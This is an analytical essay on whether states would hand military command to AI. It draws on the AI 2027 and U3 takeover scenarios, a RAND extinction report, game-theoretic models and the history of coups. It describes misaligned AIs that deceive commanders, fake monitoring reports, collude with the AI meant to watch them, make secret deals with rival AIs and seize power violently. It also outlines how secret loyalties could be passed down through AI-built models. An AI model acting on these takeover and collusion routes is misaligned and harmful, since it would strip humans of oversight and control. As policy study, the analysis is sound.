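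U3 releases the weapon two weeks into the war. (The story's dates are inconsistent, since the fighting starts in July 2026 but the outbreak comes in June.) Recruits from criminal gangs and cults work under constant surveillance in its hidden bases, producing missiles, drones and armed robots. Russia surrenders in return for vaccines and crops. America and China fire nuclear missiles at Russian cities and bombard U3's camps, many of which are decoys. By January 2027, 3% of humanity is still alive.

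U3 chose when the war would start, though no government had put it in command of any forces before the attack and it had no position in either side's chain of command. The officer who approved the first strike thought he was obeying a human superior, and people on both sides ordered and fought the rest of the war. A country that had kept AI out of its military entirely could have fallen for the same trick if its communications were as easy to break into.

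If this story is possible, an AI can take over without a handover. It still needs hard power, though, and U3 has to build its own under bombardment, in a war that it seems at first to be losing. It also depends on human helpers until 2031, when robots outnumber human labourers. A handover would have given it most of this with far less risk. Clymer warns halfway through that his guesses about what might happen are probably wildly wrong, and he does make U3 good at whatever the next step requires. But his explanation of why U3 hurries doesn't depend on those details. An AI can take over slowly only if nothing is likely to expose or overtake it in the meantime. Agent-5 does this by making a deal with its one serious rival. With several strong rivals, some of them aligned, a misaligned AI might have to choose between a violent gamble and giving up.

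### What extinction would require

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The three-person team hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

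"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", a 2025 RAND report, concludes that it would be very hard but not impossible for AI to cause human extinction. Firing all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases might come close to killing everyone, and so might industrial quantities of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. In every case, the AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems behind the threat, such as missile launch systems or chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and be able to keep going without people, because finishing the job would take further work after society began to collapse.

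A handover of command and production would give an AI the physical systems and much of the ability to carry on alone. It would not supply the objective, though it might make hiding easier. RAND's list therefore supports the view that the AI would need to control physical systems, but it does not specify whether the AI is given them, steals them or buys them. According to The Sociable, a news site, the report finds that AI could cause considerable devastation, short of extinction, if people programmed it to do so, gave it enough access to critical systems and granted it the power to make decisions, which is much closer to a handover than to a theft.

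An AI bent on human extinction might want drones as well as diseases. By Vermeer's figures, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Communities that had isolated themselves would be the hardest to reach, and Consensus-1's drones hunt these people down. But takeover requires much less than extinction. An AI facing 800,000 scattered survivors would already control almost everything, and Clymer's U3 chooses to keep its survivors alive. Likewise, an AI that controlled nuclear weapons would not need to fire them all if the threat made governments obey.

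### Whether everyone else would be defenceless

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, challenged the claim that the handover is sufficient in July 2025. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted Buterin's essay with comments. Buterin objects that the leading AI in AI 2027 gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install air filters and infection sensors in people's buildings. He estimates that cleaner air, immediate warnings of infection and stronger immunity could together cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of ten to twenty. Even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already doing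 well.

Buterin says the defence would work only under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. If a government put its whole army and police under one AI, the first condition would immediately fail. So Buterin's optimism applies mainly to scenarios where the handover is partial or other countries haven't made one. He regards military and military-adjacent actors as the main source of risk, and wants any treaty that limits advanced AI hardware to cover them too.

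Kokotajlo accepts that such defences could stop bioweapons from succeeding everywhere, and says that real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But a country that survived the first attack could still lose the war. France might protect its power grid from hackers and would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. This reply relies on the handover, because Consensus-1 can defeat countries that never trusted it by using the forces and factories that America and China gave it.

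Elsewhere in the same exchange, he puts the turning point earlier. He thinks the situation is already grim once the company that built the first superintelligence and the US government both trust it, if the AI is deceiving them. That matches the narrator's date of December 2027. The two positions are compatible, since trust leads to the handover, but they suggest different priorities. Keeping weapons away from AI could save people even after they had trusted the wrong system, if control of the army is the decisive step. But if trust is decisive, a ban on military AI would probably not last, because the AI would be advising the politicians responsible for it.

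Lukas Finnveden, another participant, suggests that a government could make the handover less dangerous by buying military AI from several companies, so that different units ran on different systems and no single AI held enough force to take over. He worries that the AIs might all be misaligned, take over together and share the gains. Tom Davidson replies that just one of them would need to side with humans and expose the rest. Finnveden favours offering the AIs a reward for doing that, but doubts that people would make a credible offer large enough to persuade them. Kokotajlo thinks America could arm itself in a way that would keep it safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He doesn't expect it to, because doing so would slow the build-up against China and the government would by then have had months of apparent proof that the AIs were loyal.

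## Whether rivalry would force states to delegate

Kokotajlo predicts that America will arm itself unsafely because the safe way is slower. This prediction describes how one country would act under the race premise, which holds that each state delegates to AI because it fears its rivals will.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how rivalry could lead states in small steps to what it calls automated warfare. Modern sensors produce more information than officers can absorb, so commanders use AI to make sense of it. Their decisions come faster, which leaves the enemy less time to respond, so the enemy adopts AI too. Fighting speeds up with each round of adoption until people can't follow it and have to leave the decisions to machines.

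They illustrate it with a short story. Military leaders have insisted for years on keeping a human in the loop for major decisions. Then a new weapon makes surprise attacks faster, and the leaders reluctantly give AI increasing control over retaliation. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their adversaries to hold back. One day a system detects an attack that isn't happening and strikes back, the other side's systems respond, and the war is over before anyone knows how it began. There is no takeover in this story because the AI is faulty rather than misaligned, but the same pressure to delegate would help a misaligned AI that was waiting to be given control of an army.

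Hendrycks and colleagues' boldest claim is that states may risk human extinction to avoid their own defeat. In a hypothetical case, leaders believe that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. People at war often see the fight as a struggle for survival, so they might rationally accept the 10% risk. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the Cold War, when both superpowers kept building weapons that frightened them, and to Kennedy's reported estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. These examples are good evidence that rivals will run terrible risks, but weaker evidence that they would choose extinction over losing, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end the crisis.

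### The argument from speed

Robert Work, a former US Deputy Secretary of Defense, used to ask how America should respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, repeated the question in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks militaries could end up in an arms race in speed. Because deciding too late can be worse than deciding badly, an army might have to use machines it doesn't trust.

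Scharre starts with the automatic mode on ships' missile defences, a narrow area where people are already too slow. He expects this area to grow over several decades, until thousands of drones on each side are reacting to each other along a whole front. People would then be able to change the drones' general instructions but not intervene in the fighting as it happened. He worries about a "flash war", by analogy with the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. War has no equivalent of the trading halts that stock exchanges can impose when prices move too violently.

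Governments have already shown some interest in automatic retaliation. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a 2014 leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system that would detect and block cyberattacks on its own and might later have launched counterattacks without human involvement.

Speed is a strong reason to let AI decide when to fire on a target, but a much weaker reason to give it the powers that matter most in the takeover accounts. A crew may have seconds to stop a missile, but generals usually have hours or days to decide which front to reinforce, and buying a new kind of drone takes months. A state could keep people in charge of these slower decisions without losing many battles because of the delay.

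Scharre gives a better reason to delegate operational command, which is coordination. Armies are divided into squads, platoons and companies because no human commander could give orders directly to 10,000 soldiers. Software could direct 10,000 drones at once and adjust them all as the enemy moved. Even so, he says in *Interview with a Drone Expert on the Future of AI Warfare* that handing all of a country's forces to an AI would require a lot of trust in it. Narrower programs that improve logistics or help with planning would bring large benefits while commanders kept control.

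In Ukraine, the clearest benefit of autonomy has more to do with jamming than with speed. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, says Ukrainian operators told him that elite drone pilots hit their targets up to 70–75% of the time, while average pilots manage perhaps 15–20%. With about half an hour's training, operators hit more than 80% of the time using drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, and sometimes the last two kilometres. Joshi seems to have got this last figure from the organisations building the systems, so it may be too high. But if it is even roughly right, an average pilot goes from using five or more drones per hit to little more than one, a gain few armies at war could ignore. They are handing over only the end of the flight, though, and a person has usually chosen the target.

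### A game with two states

A simple game shows when rivalry would push states into delegating. The numbers are illustrative and don't estimate anything.

Two states each decide whether to put AI in command of their forces, without knowing what the other will choose. If both keep humans in command, each gets 0. If only one delegates, it gains 20 from its military advantage and the other loses 40. If both delegate, these advantages cancel out. Each AI system also has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000, regardless of which state owns the system.

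With two systems that fail independently, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 2p − p². That gives these results:

| What the states do | Payoff | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans in command | 0 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One delegates: payoff to that state | 20 − 1,000p | 10 | −10 | −30 |
| One delegates: payoff to the other state | −40 − 1,000p | −50 | −70 | −90 |
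| Both delegate | −1,000(2p − p²) each | −19.9 | −59.1 | −97.5 |

At p = 1%, a state does better by delegating whatever its rival does. Delegating brings it 10 instead of 0 if the rival keeps humans in command, and −19.9 instead of −50 if the rival delegates too. So both delegate and lose 19.9 each, although both would have had 0 if they had kept humans in command. This is the prisoner's dilemma that the race premise describes.

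At 3%, each state does what it expects the other to do. If its rival holds back, delegating would now leave it 10 worse off, so it holds back too. If its rival delegates, it gets −59.1 by delegating and −70 by holding back, so delegating leaves it 10.9 better off. A state that is unsure should delegate if it thinks the chance that its rival is delegating is above about 48%.

At 5%, neither state delegates. Even if its rival has delegated, a state does better by not delegating (−90) than by delegating too (−97.5), because the added risk from a second dangerous system outweighs the benefit of restoring the military balance.

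The two turning points follow from the payoffs. Delegating first is worthwhile only if 20 is more than 1,000p, so p must be below 2%. Matching a rival is worthwhile only if the extra risk, 1,000(p − p²), is less than 40, so p must be below about 4.2%. (The second condition also holds above about 95.8%, when the rival's system is almost certain to cause a catastrophe anyway.)

Hendrycks and colleagues' 10% risk is far above both thresholds. The leaders they describe would still accept it because they think defeat is much worse than the game assumes. If the game counted being left behind as a loss of 100 instead of 40, a state would match its rival up to a risk of about 11%. If the loss were more than 250, a state would match its rival at any level of risk, since its own system can never add more than 25 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The claim about risking extinction therefore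 depends on whether leaders think losing would be at least a tenth as bad as extinction. Some probably would, especially if they expected to die in the defeat.

The assumption that the systems fail independently also matters. If both AIs share a flaw and would rebel together, as in Christiano's story, a takeover is easier, and each state also has more reason to follow the other. Once one state has delegated, its rival already faces the whole danger, and adding a second system doesn't increase it, so matching is always the better choice.

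### Where the estimates come from

No leader knows p, so leaders act on an estimate of it and a guess about what the rival has and will do. If both states believe p is 1%, they delegate. But if p is really 30%, the chance of catastrophe is 51% and each state can expect to lose 510.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 supplies most of these estimates. Its monitoring keeps the estimate of p low, its war games make delegating look more beneficial, and its reports of Chinese weapons make falling behind look more dangerous. An AI that wanted a handover could push leaders toward one by changing these estimates, without changing how they reason or convincing them that handing over an army is a good idea in itself.

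In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Sarah Kreps thinks the worst danger comes from a long period in which states can't tell how far ahead their rivals are, and suggests that a faster and more open race might shorten it. Miles Brundage disagrees, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. In terms of the game, Kreps hopes that speed would improve the estimates, while Brundage expects it to raise p.

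Software also makes a rival's strength harder to judge. In Rodriguez's published highlights from the interview, Scharre points out that a government can count its rival's aircraft and tanks but can't easily find out whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Satellites and spies could therefore have checked some of what Agent-5 told American commanders. A factory making a great many drones is hard to hide, as Russia's preparations to invade Ukraine were, but the quality of the AI directing the drones would have been much harder to check.

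Scharre gives the example of VRYAN, a warning system the Soviet Union created in the 1980s to predict an American surprise attack. It tracked possible signs of preparation, such as blood stockpiles and the whereabouts of senior leaders. But the KGB judged its agents by the reports they brought in, so the agents supplied bogus data. They didn't have to want a war to do this. An AI that wanted a larger military role could produce false reports more consistently, and perhaps for both sides.

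### What nuclear rivals delegated

The nuclear rivalry between America and the Soviet Union is a partial test of the race premise. Both governments feared an attack that would kill their leaders before anyone could order a response, so both delegated in advance.

In 1957 Eisenhower authorised certain American commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him first, and by the end of 1959 his administration had given senior commanders detailed instructions. They could act if an attack left no time to reach the President, or if communications had failed. Eisenhower kept the power to set and change these conditions, and a person would still make the decision in a crisis, though a less senior one. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a commander facing a major Russian attack might start a nuclear war if he couldn't reach the President. Kennedy left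 the authority in place, but in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The Soviet Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, went further. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, a senior official had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. If it detected explosions and could not reach the General Staff, launch authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In Yarynich's account, people therefore decided both whether to activate the system and whether to fire. Some other accounts describe Perimeter as more automatic, and Moscow has published little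 about it.

These cases support the claim that fear of acting too late can make a government give up some control over its most dangerous weapons, but not that rivalry leads to machine command, since both governments gave the final decision to human subordinates and limited when they could make it. Yarynich also thought that Perimeter made hasty decisions less likely, because a leader who saw an ambiguous warning could wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died.

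One reason for keeping people involved was that machines made mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Ground radar showed nothing. According to Scharre, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even. He reported a malfunction. Rodriguez suggested that a modern language model, unlike the hard-coded systems of the time, might also have understood the stakes and doubted the alarm. That is possible, but Scharre notes that nobody has real examples of a nuclear surprise attack to train or test such a system on, and the reasons it gave for its conclusion might not be the real ones.

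If an AI had better judgement than a government's duty officers, the government would have less reason to keep them. The nuclear precedent also required little of people, because Perimeter's crew would have had to make only one decision, perhaps once in history. Someone supervising a war between drone swarms might have to make thousands an hour.

### An arms race or slow adoption

Scharre rejects the idea that America and China are in a military AI arms race. Scholars use that term for unusually high defence spending driven by competition between countries, as with battleships in the early twentieth century. He cites a Bloomberg estimate that AI made up about 1% of the US defence budget, because the Pentagon had no good figure of its own. He calls the contest an "adoption competition", in which the winner is the country that works out how to use AI well. American companies might be 6 to 12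 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he thinks the US military is at least five years behind the companies, and perhaps ten, so the companies' lead gives it little advantage on the battlefield.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on emerging military technology at the Pentagon under Biden, makes a similar point in the ChinaTalk interview. He worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs while bureaucracy and budget rules delay their use, and that China may adopt them faster.

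Since Scharre's interview, the Pentagon has asked for much more money. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he wanted about $50 billion for autonomous and robotic systems, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026). That would be more than 3% of a proposed defence budget of nearly $1.5 trillion. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) reports that he expects the military to use hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year, and millions in later years.

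These numbers are not directly comparable with Scharre's 1%. The request of roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which may or may not be the same money, covers all the Pentagon's work on unmanned systems, including training and maintenance, according to the news site Task & Purpose. Only $4.5 billion of it, or about 0.3% of the proposed defence budget, is for what the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy. States can also race to build remotely piloted drones without handing any decisions to AI.

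Congress hasn't approved the money either. The House has proposed $60 billion of extra defence spending, mostly for munitions and current conflicts, instead of the $350 billion that was supposed to include Hegseth's $50 billion. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*, reports that the money to start the planned Autonomous Warfare Command depends on the same doubtful bill. Replicator, a programme the Pentagon launched in 2023 to build large numbers of cheap drones to counter China, had similar trouble. By 2025 it was struggling without steady funding or a permanent home, according to a commentary in Defense One (2026), and the Pentagon dissolved it in late 2025.

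So far, rivalry with China has given officials a reason to ask for autonomous weapons but hasn't forced the government to deliver them. The race premise could still be true, because it doesn't require an arms race in the scholarly sense and a war could speed up adoption considerably, as it has in Ukraine. But lags of five or ten years are hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, where the military puts a new AI to work within months.

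### Unreliable systems

An army that hands decisions to unreliable software may lose battles. The gain of 20 for delegating first could then be zero or negative, and a rival might do well to wait while the first state made the mistakes. Scharre mentions incidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence systems hit friendly forces. Even software that performs well in testing may fail against an enemy who is trying to confuse it. Scharre finds that American officers generally want to keep humans in control for this reason.

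Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, writing about military AI and global catastrophic risk, list several reasons adoption could be slow. New systems tend to be brittle, armed forces struggle to buy from technology companies that work very differently, and a well-publicised early failure could put commanders off. They also argue that political pressure has restrained the use of some weapons that once looked inevitable. Military AI has often disappointed. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a billion-dollar American programme begun in the 1980s, aimed for full machine intelligence and fell well short.

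This is a good reason to doubt that rivalry will compel a handover soon. It offers less protection against the kind of AI in the takeover accounts, because an AI can be reliable and still be misaligned. If a system fires on friendly aircraft, the army can see the failure and withdraw it. But if armed forces filter out AIs that perform badly, they will keep the ones that perform well, including any with hidden goals.

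Work's question also applies here. A commander would reject a machine that was worse than his officers in every way, but might accept one that made more mistakes if it acted much sooner.

### Deterrence that doesn't depend on speed

A state that can retaliate after being hit doesn't need to react faster than its enemy. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that this will remain true even if one country develops AI that matches people at most tasks. To disarm a nuclear rival, that country would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, without rehearsing the attack in real conditions, while the rival used decoys, moved its forces and kept its systems off networks. Even a country with a huge lead in AI and conventional weapons couldn't safely invade a nuclear power.

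If Fearon is right, being left behind harms America or China much less than the race premise suggests. If deterrence reduced the gain from delegating alone to 5 and the loss from being left behind to 10, neither state would delegate once p rose above about 1%. Hendrycks and colleagues' 99% chance of losing a war would also be hard to justify between nuclear powers, unless they were fighting over something that neither would use nuclear weapons to defend.

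Wars of that kind are a gap in the argument. A nuclear arsenal might protect a country's existence without protecting its fleet near Taiwan, and leaders could hand over conventional forces to avoid losing the fleet. Leaders may also not trust their deterrent. Scharre says America and Russia have built forces that should survive a first strike, yet still have incentives to launch on warning because an attack could leave them at a severe disadvantage. An AI seeking more authority could claim that the rival would soon be able to track submarines, and few people could prove it wrong.

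### Agreement, and what to do without it

States could also agree to keep humans in command. In the game, how hard this would be depends on p. At 3%, each state wants to hold back as long as the other does, so they mainly need to reassure each other. At 1%, each would gain by cheating, so an agreement would need inspections and penalties. Convincing both governments that the risk was 3% rather than 1% would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even if the AI were no safer.

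Inspections would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, explain that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so a state checking for military AI would have to look into its rival's economic and military secrets. As a smaller first step, they propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or separate hardware. This could make a later ban on AI command easier to verify, though the cartel wouldn't itself stop anyone from delegating. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but doesn't know how anyone could enforce it.

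In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang plan for a world in which rivalry continues. Hendrycks is also the lead author of the 2023 paper. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sells AI to the US military. Their best-known proposal is deterrence by sabotage. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, it can expect its rivals to disable the project through hacking or, at the extreme, attacks on data centres. In the game, a catastrophe hurts the state that held back as much as the state that caused it, so the cautious state would have reason to make such threats. Horowitz doubts that a state would start a war over a rival's AI, since it would have to be almost certain that coming second meant ruin, and know what to hit and when. That objection applies less to covert sabotage.

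In 2023, Hendrycks and his co-authors described military leaders automating because they didn't trust their rivals to refrain. Two years later, expecting rivals to automate, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommended putting AI into command and control, with care, because they saw it as increasingly essential to military strength. They acknowledged that a human in the loop could end up clicking "accept, accept, accept". They therefore placed less weight on human approval for every low-level engagement, but insisted on explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks as a backstop against flash war. They also suggested crisis hotlines and other confidence-building measures in case large numbers of drones stray over disputed lines or misread a signal.

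The rule requiring a person to approve severe attacks would make an accidental war less likely and would limit reviews to a number people can realistically handle. But an AI that could approve thousands of small attacks on its own could gain operational command, much as target-ranking software can, without any single attack being serious enough to need a person's approval.

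## Whether rulers would arm a force that could turn on them

The game between two rival states treats each state as a single player, but the ruler deciding for each state also has to stay in power. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) reports that armies deposed more rulers during the last century than all other forms of political instability combined. A ruler who fears being overthrown by force has a reason to refuse the handover to AI even when a foreign rival is pulling ahead.

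An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. In the older view, a ruler has to accept either the foreign threat or the risk of a coup. If the foreign threat is grave enough, she builds the army despite that risk, so coups should be most likely where foreign threats are greatest.

### A game between a ruler and a general

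McMahon and Slantchev tested this reasoning with a simple model. The ruler first picks a general, knowing how competent he is and how well his social group does under her rule, and decides how many troops and weapons to give him. He then either stays loyal or attempts a coup against her palace defences. Whoever is then in charge faces an outside threat, which could be a foreign army or a rebellion.

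The last step matters because a coup doesn't remove the outside threat, and a general who seizes power and then loses the war has gained nothing.

Let S be the strength of the army (the general's competence multiplied by his resources), T the strength of the threat, and 1 the strength of the palace defences. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the army beats the threat with probability S/(S + T). The general gets b if he serves loyally and the army wins, 1 if he rules and wins, and 0 if he loses. Attempting a coup costs him c. He stays loyal if

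b × S/(S + T) ≥ S/(S + 1) × S/(S + T) − c

The left side is what loyalty is worth to the general, and the right side is what a coup is worth to him. In their graphs, McMahon and Slantchev set b at 0.25 and c at 0.3. With those values, a general whose army has a strength of 4 would win a coup 80% of the time. If the threat has a strength of 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. If the threat has a strength of 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal.

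A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always avoid a coup. Against the threat of 4, she can safely give the general the army she would have chosen if his loyalty were certain. Against the threat of 1, she would like an army of 3, but that would provoke a coup, so she stops at about 2.2, which lowers her chance of beating the enemy from 75% to 69%.

In the model, unlike in the older view, serious threats make the army more loyal, and coups happen because the ruler doesn't know how serious the threat is. If she thinks the threat is 4 and the general knows it is 1, she gives him a large army and he uses it against her. The political scientist Michael Desch had already argued that foreign threats help civilians control their armies, and Piplani and Talmadge found that coups are less likely during wars. McMahon and Slantchev acknowledge that this finding has other possible explanations.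 For example, an army at war may have fewer opportunities to plot.

### Putting an AI in the general's place

The general's loyalty depends on having to face the enemy after a coup. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has secretly made a deal with its Chinese counterpart, so T is zero for Agent-5 whatever the American commanders believe. With T at zero and the other values unchanged, any force with more than a 55% chance of winning a coup would attempt one.

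The commanders also learn much of what they believe about the Chinese threat from Agent-5, which makes the gap between their beliefs and its information about as wide as it could be. Human armies also have a motive to exaggerate threats, because it gets them more weapons. Rulers often keep separate intelligence services to check what the generals tell them, but this wouldn't help if the same AI worked for both the generals and the intelligence services.

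Rulers can get generals who value the existing order more by choosing them from groups that do well under it. Saddam Hussein favoured Sunni Arabs, especially men from around his home town of Tikrit. Nobody knows how much a misaligned AI would value the existing order, or how to make it value that order more. Lukas Finnveden has proposed rewarding AIs for exposing a plot, which would be one way to try.

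The model also predicts that rulers will hire the most competent general available and keep him in check by limiting his resources. This contradicts the common claim that dictators prefer loyal fools. McMahon and Slantchev found that 19 of the 27 men below Saddam in Iraq's high command at the end of the war with Iran kept their posts or were promoted in the following years. They call this evidence suggestive. By the same logic, a ruler would buy the most capable AI and limit how many drones it controlled. But she can't enforce that limit if the AI also runs the drone factories and can conceal what they make, so giving it control of production weakens her main protection against it.

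The game ends once someone has faced the threat, but real rulers have to keep governing afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev warn that a sudden end to the threat would leave a ruler with a powerful army and no enemy to keep it loyal. She might prefer the hostilities to continue. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 attacks after America and China have made peace.

### Coup-proofing an army of copies

Rulers have found ways to keep strong armies without being overthrown by them. Quinlivan (1999), in *Coup-Proofing*, counts 55 attempted coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, about half of them successful. Attempts then became much rarer in countries such as Syria and Iraq, where rulers who had taken power in coups learned how to prevent further ones.

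One method is to build a second army. Saudi Arabia stationed its regular army in military cities near the borders and invasion routes. It recruited its National Guard from tribes with old ties to the royal family, and placed the Guard's main garrisons between the regular army and the capital. Quinlivan explains that such a force doesn't have to win a civil war, but it must be able to fight disloyal troops near the seat of government, and it should report to the ruler through a separate chain of command.

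Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who do this, according to *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, a Duck of Minerva feature on political scientist Erica De Bruin's book. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, a study of the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that these methods keep rulers in office longer but leave the underlying risk of a coup high.

A second army protects a ruler from the first because its members want different things. If both armies ran on copies of the same AI model, they could share a hidden goal despite having separate commanders and budgets, and the second would then no longer protect the ruler. Buying models from several companies, as Finnveden suggests, could restore the protection, unless those models shared the same flaw.

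Divided command protects a ruler by making it hard to plot a coup. A colonel who wants to overthrow the government has to approach other colonels, any of whom might report him. Copies of one AI model might not need these conversations, because each could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Those predictions could still be wrong, since copies that have seen different things may reach different conclusions. In *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending, isolated copies of Agent-4 fail to keep their lies consistent. Cutting communication between units might therefore protect a ruler more than giving those units different commanders, but it would also give up the coordination that makes AI command attractive. Human armies face a similar tradeoff. Quinlivan finds that Iraq and Syria couldn't use their full military strength because they had diverted resources to protecting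 their regimes.

Communist armies attached political officers to their units to watch the commanders, and the Chinese Communist Party still has such officers in its forces. The Iraqi Baath Party replaced suspect officers with its own members. A human political officer could watch a colonel fairly well because he understood roughly what the colonel was doing, but he would struggle to follow the reasoning behind an AI commander's thousands of orders an hour. A second AI could keep up, but it would have to be one that wouldn't collude with the first. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-4 is supposed to be monitoring Agent-5 but colludes with it.

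None of these methods works well against soldiers who stay in their barracks. Paine, in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, points out that an army can also betray a ruler by declining to defend him against an uprising. He argues that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, which often survive a change of regime intact and so have less reason to save the old one. An AI that ran a country's defences might be even more likely to survive such a change, since the next government would need it too. In the slowdown ending, China's rulers fall partly because their AI declines to defend them.

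### Soldiers raised to be loyal

The rulers of medieval Egypt tried to solve the problem by buying soldiers, called mamluks, who would have nobody else to be loyal to. Slave traders sold the rulers boys, mostly Kipchak Turks from the steppes. The boys converted to Islam and grew up in barracks, where they learned to see the sultan as their father and each other as brothers. Their master freed them after their training and expected them to keep serving his household.

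Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan in 1240, recruited and promoted large numbers of mamluks. They didn't always obey him. When he ordered his brother killed in 1249, most were unwilling to take part, though four agreed. Historians disagree about how loyal the mamluks were to him, but they never overthrew him. He died as sultan later that year, while a French crusade was advancing into Egypt.

His son Turanshah arrived from Mesopotamia to succeed him and began giving senior posts to his own followers at the mamluks' expense. On 6 April 1250 the Egyptians destroyed the crusading army and took Louis IX of France prisoner. On 2 May a group of mamluk officers murdered Turanshah. The mamluks kept members of the old dynasty as figureheads for a few years, then ruled openly. Their successors held Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

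This case is a problem for anyone who hopes to instill loyalty through training, since few armies have been raised more thoroughly to be loyal. The soldiers were loyal to al-Salih, but their loyalty didn't pass to his son. An AI built to obey one leader personally might not obey that leader's successor either.

The timing fits McMahon and Slantchev's warning, because Turanshah died less than a month after the foreign threat collapsed. In 1260, mamluk officers also killed the sultan Qutuz soon after he had beaten the Mongols. But Turanshah had also threatened the officers' careers, and that may have mattered more. His promotions, a form of coup-proofing, seem to have helped cause the coup. A government that started replacing an AI already in command of its army could provoke a coup in the same way.

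For al-Salih himself, though, the policy more or less worked. It gave him a strong army for the rest of his life, and his son suffered the consequences. A ruler who cares mostly about his own time in power might accept the same outcome.

AI developers can shape a model more thoroughly than a mamluk barracks could shape a boy, and they can run the same test on thousands of copies. But these tests mostly measure behaviour, and a mamluk waiting for the right moment to turn on his sultan would have passed them too.

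Shared danger may be a better basis for trust. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels tend to last because the leader and his commanders have a long history of dealing with each other, which makes their promises believable. An AI's record of service would be weaker evidence that it can be trusted if the AI knew all along that its users could switch it off for misbehaving.

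### Why a leader might prefer machines

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, gives a domestic reason for a ruler to want an AI army, in addition to protection against foreigners. Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry out his orders, and their reluctance to obey illegal ones has been an important check on power. AI that could fully replace soldiers would remove that check. The study is about systems far more capable than today's, which would outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and could control robots that do a soldier's physical work.

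Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. The simplest is to exploit a flawed command structure. In one example, the army rushes to buy robots as tensions with a rival rise, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to obey both him and the law but don't specify which comes first, so in some situations the robots carry out his illegal orders.

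The second is secret loyalty. A company's chief executive orders the AIs that develop new models to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on to the next, until the army buys a system that will obey him when he asks. The third is hacking, which becomes more dangerous if one developer's AIs have designed most of the army's systems and left the same weaknesses in all of them. In the fourth, a small group secretly builds its own force in automated factories, which doesn't require any government to deploy military AI.

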